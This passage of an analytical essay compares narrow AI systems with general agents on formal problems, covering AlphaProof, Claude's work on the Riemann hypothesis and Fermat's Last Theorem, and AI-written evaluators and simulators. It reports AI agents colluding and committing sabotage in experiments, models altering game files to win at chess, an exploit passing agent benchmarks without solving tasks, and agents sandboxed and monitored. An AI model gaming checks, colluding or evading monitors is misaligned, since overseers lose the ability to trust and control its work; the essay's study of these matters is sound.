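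It also leaves the ABC scenario untested. A research conjecture may need concepts that Mathlib lacks and a proof many times longer than any contest solution. AlphaProof's weak results in combinatorics could mean that wide memory and deep search soon stop helping where standard theorems and automatic solvers are less useful. They could also just reflect poorer training problems, because the automatic translator was also worst at combinatorics.

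Soares made the boldest forecast, writing in 2021, as he explained why he expected general AI fairly soon, that "good" theorem proving and "good" computer programming were "a hair's breadth away" from it. If he meant that a good theorem prover would itself be nearly general, AlphaProof is evidence against that claim, provided its results are strong enough to count as "good" theorem proving. AlphaProof can't do anything outside Lean, and turning it into a general agent would mean building most of the agent from scratch.

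He may instead have meant that by the time anyone could build a good prover, general AI would be close behind. The record fits this reading much better. General language models were among the systems that solved five Olympiad problems in July 2025, a year after AlphaProof solved three. By May 2026, agents built on Gemini were writing the proof sketches that AlphaProof Nexus used to solve open Erdős problems. AlphaProof was also less purely narrow than AlphaZero, because it relied on Gemini for its training problems, problem variants and candidate answers. A narrow prover did reach medal level first, but only by about a year and with a general model's help.

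## General AI agents and the Riemann hypothesis

AlphaProof's best-known successes were contest problems, which left open whether a machine could prove a conjecture that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Ngo had put this problem on his list and guessed that an AI could solve it without becoming a dangerous planner. Claude is a general model, and two mathematical projects from August 2026 show how it works on such problems when it can run programs and direct copies of itself.

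### What the hypothesis states

Primes become rarer as numbers grow, but their spacing looks irregular. There are 78,498 primes up to a million. The standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives 78,628, which is 130 too many. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that the conjecture Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 tightly limits how far the estimate can stray from the true count. In one modern form, the conjecture is that the error in the count up to x is always less than (√x × ln x) / (8π) once x reaches 2,657. For a million, that limit is about 550.

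Riemann studied the primes through the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

where s can be a complex number. The sum settles on a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to every other point except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly ½, which puts them on a single vertical line called the critical line.

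Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to x. If the zero's real part is β, the wave grows roughly like x^β. When x is a trillion, x^0.5 is a million and x^0.75 is a billion, so a zero well to the right of the line would make the primes far less regular.

The problem could be stated formally long before anyone solved it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Lean's library, Mathlib. The statement fits on one line: if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Alpöge and Claude could therefore work on a statement that other people had written and vetted.

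### Two thirds of the zeros

By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised this to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and his messages were mostly variations on "keep going". For a day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 sub-agents, which are copies of Claude with their own assignments. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, tested ideas against known zeros and reviewed one another's work.

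Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces the record of one sub-agent, E2, and parts of the main session. When Sumner asked for more directions in the main session, Claude described seven and commented on their prospects, calling one "Low probability, enormous payoff, finite computation." It then said it was launching four of them and left the other three for Sumner to approve. Claude also wrote E2's instructions. Choosing among research programs by their likely value is planning. Nobody had given Claude a fixed list to choose from, although every candidate was a piece of mathematics.

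E2's assignment was to find an upper limit on the number of zeros off the critical line by counting the negative directions of a certain quadratic form, which a computer can calculate from either the zeros or the primes. After fifty minutes, it concluded that this count would be zero in every range it could compute, so there was nothing to measure. An hour and a half later, it tried counting the positive directions instead.

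In outline, each zero on the line gives the form one positive direction, and each pair of zeros off the line gives it one positive and one negative direction. The form also has numbers called eigenvalues, one positive for each positive direction and one negative for each negative direction. If the eigenvalues add up to a positive number T and their squares add up to Q, at least T²/Q of them are positive. T and Q can both be calculated from the primes without knowing where the zeros are.

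In an invented example with 100 zeros, T = 100 and Q = 125, at least 100²/125 = 80 eigenvalues are positive, so at most 20 are negative. At most 20 pairs of zeros are therefore off the line, and at least 60 of the 100 zeros are on it. E2 predicted that 75% of the eigenvalues would be positive, which puts at least half the zeros on the line. Its calculations from the primes gave about 76%. Another run the next morning raised the lower bound from half to two thirds.

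E2 made no network calls. It could run calculations on a computer and cited the literature from memory, so the central idea did not depend on internet access. Other sub-agents later downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result. Claude also doubted the result. E2 put "Too strong to be new" first on its list of ways it could be wrong, and the main session at first thought the claim was probably false.

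People contributed mathematics as well as Sumner's encouragement. Claude's argument combines a line of work by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman validated the proof, and two outside experts examined the paper. Another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version of the proof. Lean could confirm that the new bound was correct, but establishing that it was new required a literature search. Anthropic did not expect the technique to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

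### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, so Claude's task in August 2026 was to translate a known proof into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the result in September as the theorem's first complete computer-checked proof.

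Dozens of Claude agents worked from August 7 to 17 on Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics. The platform keeps a graph that links every statement to the smaller statements it follows from. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and others could look up which parts were ready to work on. Claude's earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. With the graph, they proved 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of code. They also had to formalize a lot of mathematics that Mathlib lacked, including much of the theory of modular curves.

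Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The agents estimated how long each part would take and revised their estimates as they learned more. One agent expected a step to take weeks, but another finished it in just over two hours because it had already dealt with most of the difficulty in an earlier proof. In another case, an agent replaced a hard statement with an easier one that served the same purpose.

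The agents also checked whether statements were true before trying to prove them. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false lemma because it had argued a case instead of calculating it. A second agent calculated the case and found a counterexample before anyone had spent time on a proof. Lean would have rejected any attempted proof of the lemma, but those rejections would not have shown that the lemma was false, so the agents could have kept looking for a proof.

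Anthropic's accounts differ slightly on the human role. According to the timeline, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics or Lean apart from the one-line goal. Martin (2026) writes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the work relied on direction from a researcher. Both could be accurate, since a few comments on priorities can redirect a large team. The agents also adapted 106 files from two human-led projects.

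When Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, a member of the team asked whether the whole thing was formalized. A Claude agent replied that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check", because the platform had checked each piece separately. Anthropic then compiled all the pieces together and confirmed that the result relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An outside tool confirmed that the final statement was the right one, and a separately written checker accepted the proof.

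Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled Claude's code and that it checks out. He thinks the work adds essentially nothing to mathematics, since it faithfully follows the early literature, but that it shows a great deal about what AI can now formalize. Gillen and Barnett had named proving the theorem as an example of a hard task. Claude's work doesn't count as doing that task, because Wiles and others had already found the ideas.

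Anthropic later repeated the project using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, with one agent leading 999 others and no researcher directing them. Instead of Prove2Me, the agents had ordinary programming tools and a shared database, and they decided for themselves how to use the database to claim tasks and share notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was one seventh as long as the first. The two times are not directly comparable, because the agents started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first run.

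The second team had no internet access. Each agent worked in an isolated environment, where a program screened every command and file edit beforehand and a monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. The model was as general as before. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the finished model also designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

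### The proof of November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis had no known proof to translate. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found one. Alpöge had noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Their timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related mathematical result, to November 16.

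Alpöge singles out one of Claude's suggestions, which was to control a sum over the primes up to X with a chain of about √X theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. For primes up to a million, the chain would need about a thousand lifts.

*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) explains that the lifts keep certain sums over primes below x^(½ + 9ε) for every x from Y to Y^1.5, where ε is any small positive number and Y can be arbitrarily large. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push the sums above such a limit. For example, taking ε = 0.01 limits the sums to x^0.59, which rules out a zero with a real part of 0.6. Since ε can be as small as necessary, no zero can lie to the right of the line, and the zeta function's symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

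It is hard to say how much Alpöge contributed, because the only inside account is his own. He had prepared for this problem since his student days and chose the setting in which the decisive ideas worked, while Claude supplied much of the technique, including mathematics he had not mastered. In August, Claude had worked on the same hypothesis with encouragement from a non-mathematician and fallen short. By November it had an expert collaborator, but it could also use results published since then, and the model may have been better, so it is unclear from the two attempts how much each change mattered.

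Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, on four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end was exactly Mathlib's statement.
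- Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

The checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with them. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes and that one checker went through its 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the checks, but this matters little because the checking programs determine the result and other people ran them too.

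The checks settled whether the hypothesis is true, but they did not produce an explanation that mathematicians can follow. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly. The checks also do not show how Claude behaved while it worked, because a proof's validity does not depend on the process that produced it.

### Instrumental steps and misconduct

The agents in the August projects and the second Fermat run took plenty of instrumental steps. Most required some access beyond writing lines of proof:

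| Step | Example | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating | Claude gave about 60 sub-agents their own assignments | Starting copies of itself |
| Searching the literature | It downloaded 54 papers to see whether its bound was new | The internet |
| Building tools | Sub-agents wrote programs to test ideas on known zeros | A computer's command line |
| Dividing up work | Agents in the second Fermat run claimed tasks so as not to duplicate them | A shared database |
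| Avoiding wasted effort | Reviewers looked for false lemmas before anyone tried to prove them | Contact with other agents |
| Keeping records | E2 saved a note to the project's memory | Files that outlast the session |

Starting sub-agents comes closest to the resource-gathering that worries Yudkowsky and Bensinger, because each one puts more computing power on the problem. But Sumner's session included a tool for starting them, and Claude left some launches for him to decide. Computing power was a constraint in the Fermat project. When Anthropic tried to run 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they exhausted its memory, storage or processors. An agent in that position has a reason to acquire more hardware, but Anthropic's engineers supplied it by giving every agent a separate virtual machine.

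Neither Anthropic's announcement of the zeta result nor its timeline of the first Fermat run reports any misconduct. Both describe mistakes that the agents found and corrected, such as the false lemma. The lack of reported misconduct is only weak evidence that nothing worse happened, because Anthropic wrote both documents and Claude chose most of the excerpts in the timeline. The record of E2 omits the model's private reasoning, which the software did not export, and replaces many of the model's commands with summaries that Claude wrote later. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof focuses on the mathematics.

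In the same month as the zeta result, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described experiments in which groups of Claude agents colluded and committed sabotage. The experiments did not involve these proofs, but they make it unsafe to assume that a team of agents behaved well just because a report mentions no problems.

Formal mathematics removes one motive for misconduct. An agent that cannot prove a lemma gains nothing by pretending that it has, as long as the final checks are sound and nobody relies on the result before they finish. The chess-playing agents in Palisade's study could win by editing a file, whereas editing a Lean file only changes what the checker checks. But the checks would not detect that an agent had produced a correct proof on computers it had taken over without permission. Preventing that requires restrictions on the agents' access,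 like those in the second Fermat run.

### A formal problem and a general solver

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus lies between AlphaProof and these teams of agents, because Gemini outlines the proofs and leaves only individual gaps to the narrow prover. A mathematician would do most of the planning in the outline. The agents in Anthropic's second Fermat run had no specialist prover, so they wrote both the plan and the details themselves, using Lean and ordinary programming tools. A general model can now write even very long formal proofs without a narrow prover.

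People already considered the Riemann hypothesis hard before the announcement. It had been open for 167 years. Mowshowitz notes that in July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected it around 2035. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who called it the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. It is also much closer than an Olympiad problem to the level of difficulty that Gillen and Barnett had in mind.

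The proof supports both sides of the dispute. Ngo was right that the problem was isolated enough from the world for an AI to help solve it without any known attempt to seize resources or resist shutdown. Because the statement was formal, people could verify the answer in a day without trusting Claude. But Ngo also wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be, and here the evidence favors Yudkowsky and Bensinger. As the practical version of their claim predicts, the first system to reach the Riemann hypothesis was a general model of the kind that also runs programs, directs teams and designs proteins.

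Yudkowsky also argues from the proof that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. If so, the distinction between formalizable and other problems offers less safety than it seems to, because training on automatically scored problems could produce a system whose skills extend far beyond them. Although the proof shows that a general model can excel at a formal problem, it does not show how far the training behind it carries over to problems without a checker.

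It also does not show that a narrow prover would have failed. The finished proof is written in Lean, so every line lies within the kind of action space that AlphaProof searches. The difficulty was finding the proof, and a general model had several advantages in doing so, including knowledge of the literature, the ability to invent useful definitions, and a human collaborator it could talk to. A fair comparison would give a narrow prover similar computing power, the same library and months of an expert's help. By 2026 the leading companies were putting most of their effort into general models, so the order of events partly reflects what they chose to build.

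"General" also describes what a model knows and can learn, which is separate from what its operators let it do. The 1,000 agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem knew what email, money and other people's computers were, so they could have drawn up plans involving them. Their environment was built to let them act on files, proofs and a shared database. AlphaZero had no such knowledge, so its designers could rely on its ignorance as well as its list of legal moves. The operators of a general model have to rely on restrictions and on any training that has taught the model not to look for ways around them.

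## What the cases share and where they differ

Claude could use programs and a broad knowledge of mathematics when working on the Riemann hypothesis, whereas AlphaZero could only move pieces. A computer could check the result in both cases. The table compares the main cases.

| System | Chooses among | Score | Data | Who put the problem in this form | Unintended solutions | Do general agents now do this work? |
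|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Legal moves | Result of the game | Its own games | The games' inventors | None known | Not at its level |
| Cicero | Orders and English messages | Expected result and closeness to human play | Self-play and 40,408 human games | The game's inventor and Meta's engineers | False promises | They play, but how they compare with Cicero is unclear |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | Distance from measured structures | Measured structures and natural sequences | Biologists, CASP's organizers and DeepMind | None known | Mainly with specialist tools or a close template |
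| AlphaChip | Grid cells for macros | Wire length, congestion and density | 20 TPU blocks and its own layouts | Google's engineers | High-scoring layouts with poor timing | They assist specialist programs |
| AlphaEvolve | Computer programs | An evaluator written for each problem | Gemini's general training | The user | Exploits of approximations and rounding errors | It already contains a general model |
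| AlphaProof | Proof steps in Lean | Lean's check and the proof's length | Code, mathematical text and 80 million statements | Lean's users, with Gemini translating the training problems | Proofs of badly stated theorems | Yes, including much longer proofs |
| Models in Palisade's chess study | Any command on the computer | Result recorded by the game's software | General training | Palisade | Altered game files | They are general agents |
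| Claude's mathematical projects | Text, commands and tasks for copies of itself | Lean's check of the final proof | General training | Mathematicians and Mathlib's contributors | None reported | Claude is a general agent |

Whether a system finds unintended solutions seems to depend more on how it is scored than on how hard the problem is. Winning is the whole aim of chess, so AlphaZero could not score well without achieving what its designers wanted. AlphaChip's score and many of AlphaEvolve's were proxies for the real aim, and the search found places where the two differed. In Palisade's study, the score matched the aim, but the models could edit the file that recorded it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an exploit scored 100% on three well-known tests of AI agents without solving any tasks. The official evaluators ran in an environment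 that the agents could modify.

General agents have gone furthest in replacing narrow systems at writing proofs and programs. Narrow systems are still ahead at chess and at predicting protein structures without a template. This is probably because language models learn from text, which contains many proofs and programs but few explanations of how to turn a protein sequence into coordinates.

### Hassabis's criteria for a suitable problem

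Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he listed three features that make a problem suitable for AI: a massive space of possible combinations, a clear objective to optimize, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator.

The first criterion, a vast search space, holds in every case. For example, Hassabis cites an estimate of 10^300 possible shapes for a typical protein. But a vast space makes a problem harder, so this criterion explains why a problem needs AI, not why AI succeeds. The other two criteria distinguish the cases better, especially when the comparison includes two tasks from Ngo's list that AI still can't do.

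| Problem | Clear objective? | Data or a good simulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | The rules are a perfect simulator |
| Diplomacy | For the game, but not for a single message | The rules cover orders, and human games supply data on people |
| Protein structure | Yes | Decades of measurements |
| Chip floorplanning | Only a stand-in during training | The accurate software is slow and the fast score is inaccurate |
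| AlphaEvolve's problems | Yes, if the evaluator is sound | The evaluator tests each program directly |
| Olympiad problems and the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Lean carries out every proof step exactly |
| Founding a billion-dollar company | Yes | Some data, but no accurate simulator |
| Curing cancer | Yes, but results take years | A lot of data, but no accurate simulator of a patient |

Floorplanning is the weakest fit among the solved problems, and AlphaChip's results are also the most disputed. The company is a useful contrast because its objective is as clear as a chess score, but it is hard to find out what a plan would lead to. Nobody can test business plans by starting a million companies, the way a program can test chess strategies by playing millions of games in a day.

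The criteria don't predict when a problem will be solved or what kind of system will solve it. The Riemann hypothesis met them about as well as an Olympiad problem did, yet AlphaProof solved Olympiad problems in 2024, and a general model solved the hypothesis two years later. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it helps complete the proof.

Hassabis also conjectures that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently model any pattern found in nature. If so, many scientific problems could meet the third criterion once someone collects enough data. But an accurate model of a cell would not settle which experiments to run or which outcome to aim for.

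### When "formalizable" becomes circular

Defenders of the claim about planning can reply that these successes show only that the problems were formalizable. The reply is meaningful if "formalizable" keeps its original definition, because anyone can check in advance whether a problem has clearly defined answers and an automatic score. Protein structure prediction had both by 1994, when CASP began, 26 years before AlphaFold 2. The Riemann hypothesis had a formal statement in Mathlib before Claude proved it.

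The reply becomes circular if the only evidence that a problem was formalizable is that a narrow system solved it. If a narrow system produced a cure for pancreatic cancer next year, and a defender said that the problem must have been formalizable all along, then no narrow success could ever count against the defender's claim. Critics can make the opposite mistake by insisting that every unsolved problem is unsolved only because no one has formalized it yet.

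Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, described the underlying difficulty half a century ago. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) compares "ill structured" problems to UFOs, since people define both by what they are not. Each explained sighting shrinks the category, but it can never be shown to be empty while one sighting remains unexplained. Simon collected six requirements that a well-structured problem might have to meet:

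1. A definite test for any proposed solution, which a machine can apply.
2. A way to represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. A way to represent every move the solver might make or consider.
4. A way to represent anything the solver could learn about the problem.
5. A completely accurate model of what actions do, if the problem involves acting on the world.
6. A practical amount of computation for all of this.

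Simon found that even theorem proving and chess do not fully meet these requirements. A prover may need an idea from outside the terms of the original problem, such as an analogy with another proof, which conflicts with the fourth requirement. Chess programs cannot calculate the best move for certain, so they have to estimate it. He concluded that there is no sharp boundary, and that how well structured a problem is depends partly on the power of the solver. This makes it hard to draw a line in advance, because the line moves as computers improve. The fifth requirement is the most useful here. It does not apply to proofs, and a board game's rules satisfy it, but curing cancer falls far short of it.

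In the more recent *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that AI is easier to train on a task with five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a computer can check a solution in seconds, it can check many at once, the check closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions from worse to better. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. The prediction is hard to disprove, since a failure could always mean that the problem wasn't solvable. His example, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1, avoids this difficulty because any improvement on the record counts as progress.

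Wei's list also gives a reason to expect trouble with AlphaChip, whose quick score did not closely track the quality of the finished chip.

To test the reply fairly, both sides could agree now on a list of unsolved problems. For each one, outsiders would record whether answers have a fixed format, how long it takes to score an answer, how well the scores match experts' judgments, and how much data or how good a simulator is available. Defenders of the threshold version would then name the problems they think no system can solve without open-ended plan search. If a narrow system solved one of those, it would count against them, and they could not reclassify the problem afterwards. The critics would lose support if narrow systems repeatedly failed on problems that rated well on these measures.

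Even apart from the circularity, the word "only" makes the concession sound smaller than it is, because mathematicians failed for more than a century to solve some formalizable problems.

### Problems that began formal and problems that people made formal

Chess has been a formal problem for as long as it has had fixed rules, whereas protein structure prediction became one through decades of discoveries. *Artificial Intelligence for Science* (Battleday and Gershman, 2024) traces some of them. Frederick Sanger discovered that proteins are chains of amino acids. X-ray studies and other experiments showed that a protein's function depends on its three-dimensional shape. Christian Anfinsen let unfolded proteins refold in a test tube and concluded that the sequence alone determines the shape under natural conditions. Without Anfinsen's conclusion, there would have been little reason to look for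 a program that takes a sequence and returns a structure.

Researchers also narrowed the question. The original problem was to explain how a chain physically folds, but AlphaFold 2 predicts only the final shape. This let researchers use evolutionary records, which contain evidence about finished structures but little about the steps leading to them. The narrower question also left gaps, such as predicting how a new mutation changes the shape. Battleday and Gershman credit AlphaFold 2's designers with narrowing the question, but CASP had been scoring final structures since 1994, so the designers inherited much of that choice.

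Battleday and Gershman call solving a specified problem the "easy problem" of science and coming up with the problem the "hard problem". They illustrate the difference with STAHLp, a program that rediscovered the role of oxygen in chemical reactions. Its creators gave it two statements about mercury and a set of rules for finding and repairing contradictions. The program detected that the statements conflicted and added oxygen to one of them. But the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier had begun with a mass of inconsistent observations, at a time when most chemists in continental Europe did not think air took part in reactions. He had to decide air mattered, build equipment to measure it, and insist that the weights before and after a reaction balance. STAHLp's creators had already made the equivalent decisions with hindsight.

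Simon knew the objection that people do the hard part of solving a problem when they give it structure. He and Allen Newell replied that, if this were true, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be difficult, because the solver could reuse the structure for the rest. The history of protein structure prediction supports them. CASP's first contestants had an answer format and a scoring rule, but it still took more than two decades for entrants to do well. Simon nevertheless granted that much of the effort of solving problems goes into structuring them.

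Simon also doubted that structuring a problem requires a special kind of thought. An architect who starts with only "design a house" soon splits the job into parts, such as a floor plan, a frame and a heating system, and recalls what each part requires when work on it begins. At any moment the architect is working on a fairly well-structured piece, although the whole job meets none of the six requirements for a well-structured problem. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how some fourteen departments of the British navy designed a battleship.

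In a large, open-ended job, narrow programs might suit each department's task, but something would still have to divide up the work, notice that the guns and the engines need the same space, and decide which requirement to relax. Claude did this kind of coordination in the protein-design project with the help of long instructions from people.

"Making a problem formal" covers two kinds of work, and one resembles open-ended plan search more than the other. Choosing a format for the answers and a rule for scoring them takes judgment, but someone can do it at a desk, much like inventing a useful definition in mathematics. Filling the Protein Data Bank took open-ended planning. For protein structure, people had done both kinds of work before any AI system started on the problem. A narrow system can therefore avoid open-ended planning if people do it first, but the system can't solve the problem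 until they have.

### AI systems that choose their own problems

General models have recently begun to do some of this preparatory work. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a person set a broad area in one or two sentences, and an AI agent chose its own question, ran the study on a laptop and wrote a paper. Fujimura reports all five runs, and each finished without research advice from people. Two AI models reviewed the papers and gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They mostly judged the papers good enough for a workshop but not for a leading conference, and rated them higher for correctness than for novelty. Fujimura had not calibrated these reviews against human decisions.

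The agents' choices depended heavily on the instructions. In an earlier test, Fujimura replaced the field, computer science, with a hint about problems in society, and 14 of the 15 candidate questions then concerned society. In the five final runs, the agents wrote 77 candidates and repeatedly settled on the same few resources. Four of the five papers used numerical summaries of satellite images. The procedure encouraged this by requiring agents to revise or discard any question whose AI judgments they could not check against public data. They were therefore mostly choosing among problems they could already formalize with other people's data.

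*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers later wrote. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals that matched no later paper as less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers that matched no AI proposal. This suggests that the unmatched AI proposals were not generally good ideas that people had missed.

Even when given a question, agents may not be able to work out what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 of model usage. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had dropped promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial data sets. Their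 own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research design. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and newer models have since come out. Still, the agents had most trouble deciding what evidence would settle the question, which is close to writing an evaluator for it.

### Evaluators written by AI

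Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested evaluator-writing directly. They gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks, such as repairing software or handling a customer's request, and asked for a program that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The score is

percentage of valid solutions accepted + percentage of invalid solutions rejected − 100

so a program that rejects everything gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. In the common setup, GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.1. It accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. All 19 models were better at rejecting than at accepting.

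Many of the evaluators rejected solutions their authors had not thought of. For one credit card task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless look-up the instructions allowed, so its evaluator rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tried to test the evaluator on its own solution, but that solution also omitted the look-up, and the model never confirmed that any complete solution passed.

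An evaluator like this would stop a search from succeeding, while one that is too lenient would invite specification gaming. GPT-6 Astra's evaluators accepted 7.4% of the solutions that Yin and colleagues designed to fool them. That error rate could matter a great deal in a strong search, because the search keeps whatever the evaluator accepts.

Better instructions help, as Zhang and colleagues found when they gave one model guidance on what evidence its evaluators would see, which unstated rules might apply and how strict to be. They measured how closely its evaluators agreed with the official ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement reached 0.79 on customer-service tasks, compared with 0.16 to 0.73 for the same model in seven ordinary setups, but only 0.47 on difficult command-line tasks. They also point out that AlphaEvolve and similar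 systems have all relied on evaluators that existed before the search began.

People write faulty evaluators too. Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of their 267 original tasks because the official evaluators were defective. In 35 of these, the software counted skipped tests as passes. So the results show that the models do poorly compared with a perfect evaluator, but not how far they are from an ordinary human programmer.

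For science itself, the obstacle is deciding what to reward. According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), nobody has yet designed a reward that meaningfully measures a discovery's novelty, impact or reproducibility.

### Simulators written by AI

A general model can also write the simulator that a narrow search needs. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game and records of a few games played at random. The model wrote a program to list the legal moves and work out the result of each, then corrected the program until it reproduced the recorded games or the budget ran out. An ordinary tree search then used the program to choose moves. In nine of ten games, including some invented for the study, this combination matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The general model turned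 the rules into code and the search considered only moves in the game, but people had already written the rules.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that a simulator can reproduce recorded games and still be inadequate for planning. If those games were played at random, they may never reach a rare rule that matters in serious play. Simulators of ordinary work can have the same weakness. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that simulated loan applications. Every applicant in the records had taken one day to fill in a form. The program reproduced all the recorded results, but it had fixed the time at one day for everybody. When the researchers asked what would happen if one applicant finished in a second, the program still used one day, so its answer was a day late.

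Planning consists of answering what-if questions, since a planner needs to know what would happen if it did something new. Programs written by two Claude models gave wrong answers to 4.4% of these questions, and programs by open-weight models were wrong about ten times as often. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues built a checker that removed nearly all the Claude programs' errors while accepting 80.1% of answers. But when they added one worker to the simulated business, every program failed to reproduce the new records, and the checker accepted none of their answers.

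AI-written simulators of physical systems vary in quality. *SimulatorCoder* (2026) reports that an AI-written simulator of a neural-network chip was about as accurate as an existing hand-built simulator. In one test from *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026), no language model produced a working file for a network of pipes in Modelica, a specialist modeling language. The chip was designed by people and has known rules, and its simulator could be compared with an established program. A simulator of a cancer patient would have neither known rules nor an established program to compare with, and checking it would mean collecting new measurements from people.

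## Whether the cases refute the claim

AlphaZero and AlphaFold refute the strict version of the claim, but its defenders had already abandoned that version. The two sides still disagree about science, medicine and other work that involves more interaction with the world. Both argue mostly from general principles there, and the cases can test only some of those principles.

### Skill at science and skill at gaining power

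In 2021 Ngo used evolution to argue that AI may become very good at science well before it becomes good at taking power. Natural selection adapted human brains a great deal for competing with other people but little for science, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Engineers also choose what to train AI on, and they don't have to make it spend its days trying to survive, as human ancestors did.

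Ngo did not expect such an AI to be narrow. In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he said he hoped only that it would be far worse at gaining power than at science. He imagined someone watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans took over without solving it, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics. AI has reversed that order, since Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 and no AI has taken over the world. This fits Ngo's argument, but it would also be expected because people asked Claude for a proof and didn't ask it to take over the world. A commenter had raised the same problem with the evolution example, noting that the animals may have left the hypothesis unsolved because they weren't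 very interested in it.

An AI's lack of skill at gaining power also protects people only if harming them is difficult. Another commenter noted that humans survive only within certain ranges of temperature, pressure and air composition, so killing everyone might be easier than solving the scientific problems.

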